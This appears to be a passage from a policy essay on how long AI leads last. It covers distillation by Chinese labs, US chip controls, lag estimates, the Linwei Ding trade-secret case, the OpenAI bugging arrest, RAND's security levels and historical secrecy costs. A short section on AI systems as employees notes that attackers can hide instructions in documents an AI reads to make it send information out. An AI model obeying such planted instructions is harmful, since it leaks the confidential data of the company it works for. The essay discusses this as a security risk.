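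In the autumn of 2026 American companies tightened their defences, which gave a rough test of these claims. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from altering the record of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and had missed the date. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. According to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), Moonshot had meanwhile begun distilling Google's and Meta's models.

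If the source is right, distillation had been saving Z.AI time. It was evidently not the company's only method, since Z.AI released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, that same week. The delay is also a poor test of the defences against distillation, because the United States restricted Chinese access to overseas computing in the same month. Tom's Hardware blamed the delay on the lack of chips, while Reuters's sources said the chip rule could cause further delay. The evidence so far probably best supports Chan's view that the defences will mainly slow the smaller releases between flagships, which rely on post-training.

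### How long leads last now

To measure a lag between AI developers, researchers usually take a test score that a leading model reached and count the months until a follower's model reaches it. The estimates from 2026 are all under a year:

| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the best closed ones | about 4 months | Epoch AI, a research organisation |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier | 3 to 6 months | Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser |
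| The same gap on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months | the UK government's AI Security Institute |
| Z.AI's GLM 5.3 behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese models after the autumn restrictions | up to 9 months | a forecast in Tom's Hardware |

For comparison, the American lead in the atomic bomb lasted 49 months. The AI figures compare different models on different tests, so they do not show that the gap has grown steadily from four months to nine. They also only roughly measure leads between states, since most leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese and the best closed ones American. The lag could look too short if a developer trained its model to do well on public tests, or if a leader kept its best model private. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos, its strongest cybersecurity model, only to members of a closed programme,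 according to Engadget.

It can be hard to say why a lead ended, as with the first reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, 130 days later. At least five causes could have shortened the gap.

Open publication certainly played a part. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that it had used reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), and that results improved with more training and more time to think. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, the announcement proved that the technology was possible, and it also hinted at how to build it. Independent work played a part too. Alibaba and Google had both released experimental reasoning models by the end of December, so several laboratories had evidently been working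 on similar ideas.

Distillation is possible but harder to establish. The Shanghai paper shows that Chinese researchers were training on o1's answers by November. But OpenAI did not let users see o1's full reasoning, and o1 is not among the models that the American agencies say DeepSeek distilled. Web pages also contain a lot of text written by American models, so a developer can end up training on some of it without querying those models.

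Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek used stolen files. People do steal from AI companies, as in the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding, but DeepSeek could have built R1 without theft. The spread of methods through staff who change companies is the hardest to detect, and a method that a new employee brought could look the same in the finished model as one that the rival stole or discovered alone. Server logs and dated research notes could show which happened, but companies rarely publish them.

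### What could lengthen a lead

Chip controls restrict computing power, which every kind of copier needs. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. Under guidance from 1 December, some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. People familiar with Moonshot said that losing all such access could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Z.AI's GLM-5.5, designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters, could be delayed until 2027.

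The controls may become less effective over time. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the shift to Chinese chips could leave the industry less vulnerable to such restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The controls are also much less of an obstacle to a thief who wants to run one stolen model than to a company that needs to train its own.

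Keeping a model unreleased protects it from distillation, because outsiders cannot query it. Once a model is released, copiers can target it quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But a company earns nothing from customers who cannot use its model, and someone can still steal an unreleased model's weights. Strong defences may give a released model some of the same protection. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, its most advanced public model, and turned to an older one.

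Publishing less would slow rivals who learn from papers, but they could still find the same methods themselves. American developers also benefit from open Chinese work, and would be worse off if Chinese companies responded by publishing less too.

AI that speeds up research could put a leader further ahead in research done while leaving its rival the same number of months behind. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, and the rival builds its own such model six months later. By then the leader is ahead by 12 months of research at the old speed, but both now work twice as fast, so the rival still reaches each result six months later. If the rival had stolen the model as soon as the leader built it, and had the computers to run it on the same scale, its research would have doubled in speed at once and it would have been only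 three months behind.

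## Who holds AI secrets, and what guarding them would cost

The scientists at Los Alamos lived behind a fence, and censors read their mail. Most people who know how to build the leading AI systems work for private companies, live where they like and can move to a competitor at short notice. Guarding what they know would mean changing how they work, and people disagree about whether the protection would justify those changes.

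### Two workforces

| | Manhattan Project | Leading American AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | the army and its contractors | private firms competing with one another |
| People | over 100,000 at the peak, few of whom knew a useful secret | thousands with access to important secrets |
| Vetting | army investigations | ordinary hiring checks, with no clearance for most jobs |
| Moving to a rival | hardly possible | common and legal |
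| Heaviest penalty for spying | death | 15 years in prison per count |
| Main motive in known cases | political conviction | money |

The figure of "thousands" comes from Aschenbrenner, who wrote in Situational Awareness in 2024 that the laboratories did almost no background checks and hardly separated one project from another. Some developers have tightened their security since. Under the formula in the American classification handbook, a group of 5,000 has a 5 percent chance of including a spy, or about 40 percent at the top of the formula's margin of error. Few AI researchers have clearances, so the higher figure is probably the better guess.

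The formula covers only deliberate betrayal, but people also legally take a lot of know-how with them when they change jobs. California, where most of the large American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can sue over copied files, but not over the general skill an employee gained there, and a judge may struggle to decide whether a training method belongs to the company or is part of that skill. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Aschenbrenner had warned a year earlier that a Chinese laboratory could offer the same.

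Many of these researchers come from China. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts their share at nearly half of top-tier talent, but that figure, from the think tank MacroPolo, is for researchers worldwide, classified by where they earned their first degree. At American institutions, MacroPolo found that 38 percent came from China, about the same as the share from the United States. A standard government background check can take months or years, and AI Frontiers doubts that investigators could complete one for a large part of this workforce.

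### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an AI company's own employee began at Google in 2022. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, worked on the programs that make graphics chips run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains AI models. His job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the whole system. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading them to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Before uploading them, he copied their contents into new documents on his work laptop, which kept Google's monitoring from detecting the uploads immediately.

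The seven categories of trade secret in the indictment covered hardware and software for training models: the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, a networking card, and the system that distributes work among thousands of chips. None covered a model's weights. Prosecutors counted over 500 files in 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, and over 1,000 in 2025. At the trial they put the total at more than 2,000 pages, about a fifth of the number Soviet spies are thought to have taken from the Manhattan Project.

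Three weeks after the first upload, a start-up in Beijing offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell a system for managing large clusters of AI chips. In one document, the company mentioned experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

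Google caught him because of a smaller upload he made from China on 2 December 2023. When an investigator asked about it, Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was abroad.

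Google had guards, badge readers, automatic checks for suspicious logins and a system that monitored data leaving the network. Prosecutors had a reason to praise these measures, because information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. But Google's records held evidence of the first uploads for 19 months before anyone looked at it.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic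 espionage charges. The evidence included Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

In June the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused Ding a new trial and wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August he threw out the seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found that Ding had at most come to intend "to make money off the Chinese government", and only in late 2023, after the main uploads (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

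On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The fine was $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is challenging his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

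In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), but the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital.

Ding's sentence was light compared with those in the aircraft cases, where Su Bin got 46 months and Noshir Gowadia got 32 years. The Department of Justice reported a sentence of nearly four years for an engineer named Gong, who stole trade secrets for chips that can be used in radar. Like Ding, Gong had applied to Chinese talent programmes.

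Nobody has shown that the files saved anyone time. Zhisuan is defunct, according to Ding's lawyers, and the public record does not show that it ever built its system. The case raises more concern about detection. In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If so, a trained spy with the same access could presumably have gone unnoticed for longer.

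### A bug behind a television

The most recent case involves spoken secrets. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and an engineer at the company. He was charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

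Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes the complaint against the employee. Security cameras had recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. These are allegations, and the complaint gives no purpose for the recordings he is accused of making. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

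OpenAI said the engineer had planted the bug only a few days before it was found, so OpenAI noticed much sooner than Google did with Ding. But a physical bug is easier to notice than an upload, which is one line among millions in a log.

Other disputes stay between companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before he accepted a job at OpenAI. Companies can also dismiss suspects quietly to avoid publicity, much as army officers removed suspects from the Manhattan Project without a trial, so companies probably know of more cases than have become public.

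### When the employee is an AI system

AI systems now write much of the leading developers' code and do part of their research, so they read many of the same files as the staff. They are easier to guard than people in some ways, because they do not need money, have relatives abroad or resign to join a competitor. The company can also record everything an AI system reads and give each copy only the files for one task, which is stricter compartmentalisation than the scientists at Los Alamos would have accepted.

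But anyone who takes over an employee's account may also be able to use the AI system behind it. Ding spent almost a year collecting his files, while an AI system could search and summarise thousands of documents in an afternoon. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the system will read, to make it send information out.

The handbook's formula doesn't work for copies of one AI model, because it assumes each person is a separate risk. The copies share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on thousands. Background checks don't help either, since they were designed to find debts, lies and foreign contacts.

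### RAND's five security levels

In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for algorithmic insights, each matched to a class of attacker. They build on an earlier RAND study that did the same for model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | basic security habits |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets | normal good practice in the industry |
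| 3 | organised criminals and insiders | formal classification of data, a programme to detect insiders, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state agencies | isolated and shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | the same kinds of measure, with stricter separation of people and information |

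The levels describe what would probably be necessary to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but not which level a company should choose. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought a rival was more likely to try to steal the weights.

The experts RAND consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting or questioning staff and exploiting careless habits, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. An amateur who can't break into a company's network can still listen to an engineer at a party or a conference. The rating is expert judgement and does not measure how often such attempts succeed. The insider cases fit it, since Ding and, if the charges are true, Alfozan needed only the access their jobs gave them. Su Bin's partners, however, stole aircraft files through the network without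 recruiting anyone.

The study's main defence, compartmentalisation, reduces both the number of people who know a whole method and the number of machines that store it. Other defences limit what one insider can do alone. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began to require two authorised people to approve risky tasks, Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers.

Levels 4 and 5 would radically change how a research company works. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, told AI Frontiers that level 5 would not force everyone into a sealed government-style facility, because most of the work does not require reading the full weights of the best model. Only small groups would face the extreme rules. But he was talking about weights, and the later study on insights, which he co-wrote, predicts much broader restrictions on daily work.

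### Whether to lock the laboratories down

Aschenbrenner wants the strictest measures, and soon. All data centres holding the models, including those that serve customers, would have no outside connection and be as well guarded as a military base. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs, and the NSA would regularly try to break in. He argues that private companies cannot do this alone because they lack the authority to investigate staff deeply or threaten leakers with prison. A security expert told him that even after a crash effort by a private company, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent.

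He argues that these security measures would be worth a slowdown in research if every company adopted them. A company that slows by 10 percent is hurt if its competitors don't, so each is tempted to avoid the measures. If they all slowed by 10 percent, he says, the United States would keep 90 percent of its pace as a lead instead of losing everything to theft.

The case for a lockdown depends on how much is leaking. A 10 percent slowdown over two years would mean 2.4 months of lost progress, so a lockdown is worthwhile only if it sets the rival back by more than that. It easily would if Chinese laboratories were getting every secret immediately, but estimates from 2026 put the models that followers release roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. Followers also learn from published papers, their own research and distillation, none of which sealed rooms would stop. Nobody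 outside the intelligence services knows how much of the catching up is due to stolen secrets, so the case for a lockdown can't be settled by calculation.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warned that blocking every avenue of espionage could take years and drive out foreign talent. They still want model weights protected, chiefly from terrorists. Between great powers they would rely on deterrence, since each can sabotage a rival's AI project that threatens to gain a decisive lead. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a policy institute, said in AI Frontiers that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

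Others doubt that any company can reach level 5, the top level. The RAND researchers think some of the measures may be impossible without government help. Nevo added that there is still no way to be sure that nobody can extract the secrets of an AI system connected to the internet. A company aiming for level 5 might therefore have to withhold its best model from paying customers.

Both sides agree that companies could do much now to improve security. RAND thinks an ordinary company could reach the first three levels, and Aschenbrenner wrote that the easy improvements were well within the laboratories' abilities. His best argument may be that if a government will one day demand tight security anyway, building it up gradually should disrupt research less than imposing it all at once in a crisis. RAND likewise advises companies that may need the higher levels to start planning the buildings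 and the vetting years ahead.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States has driven out a leading foreign scientist before. Qian Xuesen came from China on a scholarship in 1935, became a rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, and in 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

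The next year the army withdrew his clearance because the FBI alleged that he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, after talks in which it also sought the return of Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In 1956 the scientist became head of China's new missile research institute, and in October 1966 China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead.

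Kimball may have overstated the loss. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and advisers until 1960, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. China would probably have built missiles without Qian, but more slowly. He could choose problems, organise a programme and train engineers, and those skills did not become obsolete during his five years of detention. Stolen drawings would have been much less useful than Qian to a country with few rocket engineers.

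A rule excluding foreigners from the Manhattan Project would have kept out Fuchs, the project's most damaging spy, but also Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. It would have missed most of the spying, because six of the seven spies known at the American sites were born in the United States. The comparison with China today is imperfect, because Beijing pays its citizens abroad to bring back technology and can put pressure on their families, so a Chinese researcher may face demands that refugees from Hitler never faced. That is a better reason to monitor what people do with files, as Google eventually did with Ding, than to turn away more than a third of the top researchers at American institutions, many of whom would find work with Chinese competitors.

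### What earlier secrecy cost

Szilard claimed that compartmentalisation delayed the bomb's uranium by eighteen months. If it delayed the bomb itself by that long, secrecy shortened the United States' lead by about as much as the spies did. Szilard strongly opposed the policy, so his figure is probably too high, and the spies would have found more to steal without any secrecy. But even a delay of a few months should count against secrecy, and nobody seems to have measured the equivalent delay for an AI company.

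Secrecy laws also affect allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to start the bomb project and build the weapon. Britain had to develop its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Several leading AI researchers and one of the main laboratories are in London, so if the United States locked down AI, it would have to decide early on whether to cut off Britain again.

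Wellerstein warns that secrecy regimes outlive their usefulness. The 1946 act treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the government released it, and that rule is still American law. In 1979, more than twenty years after the Soviet Union acquired the hydrogen bomb, the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the bomb works. The article's author had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

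AI secrets may make this problem worse, because some algorithmic insights lose their value within weeks. A law written for an emergency could still restrict what researchers may publish long after every competitor has the same methods.
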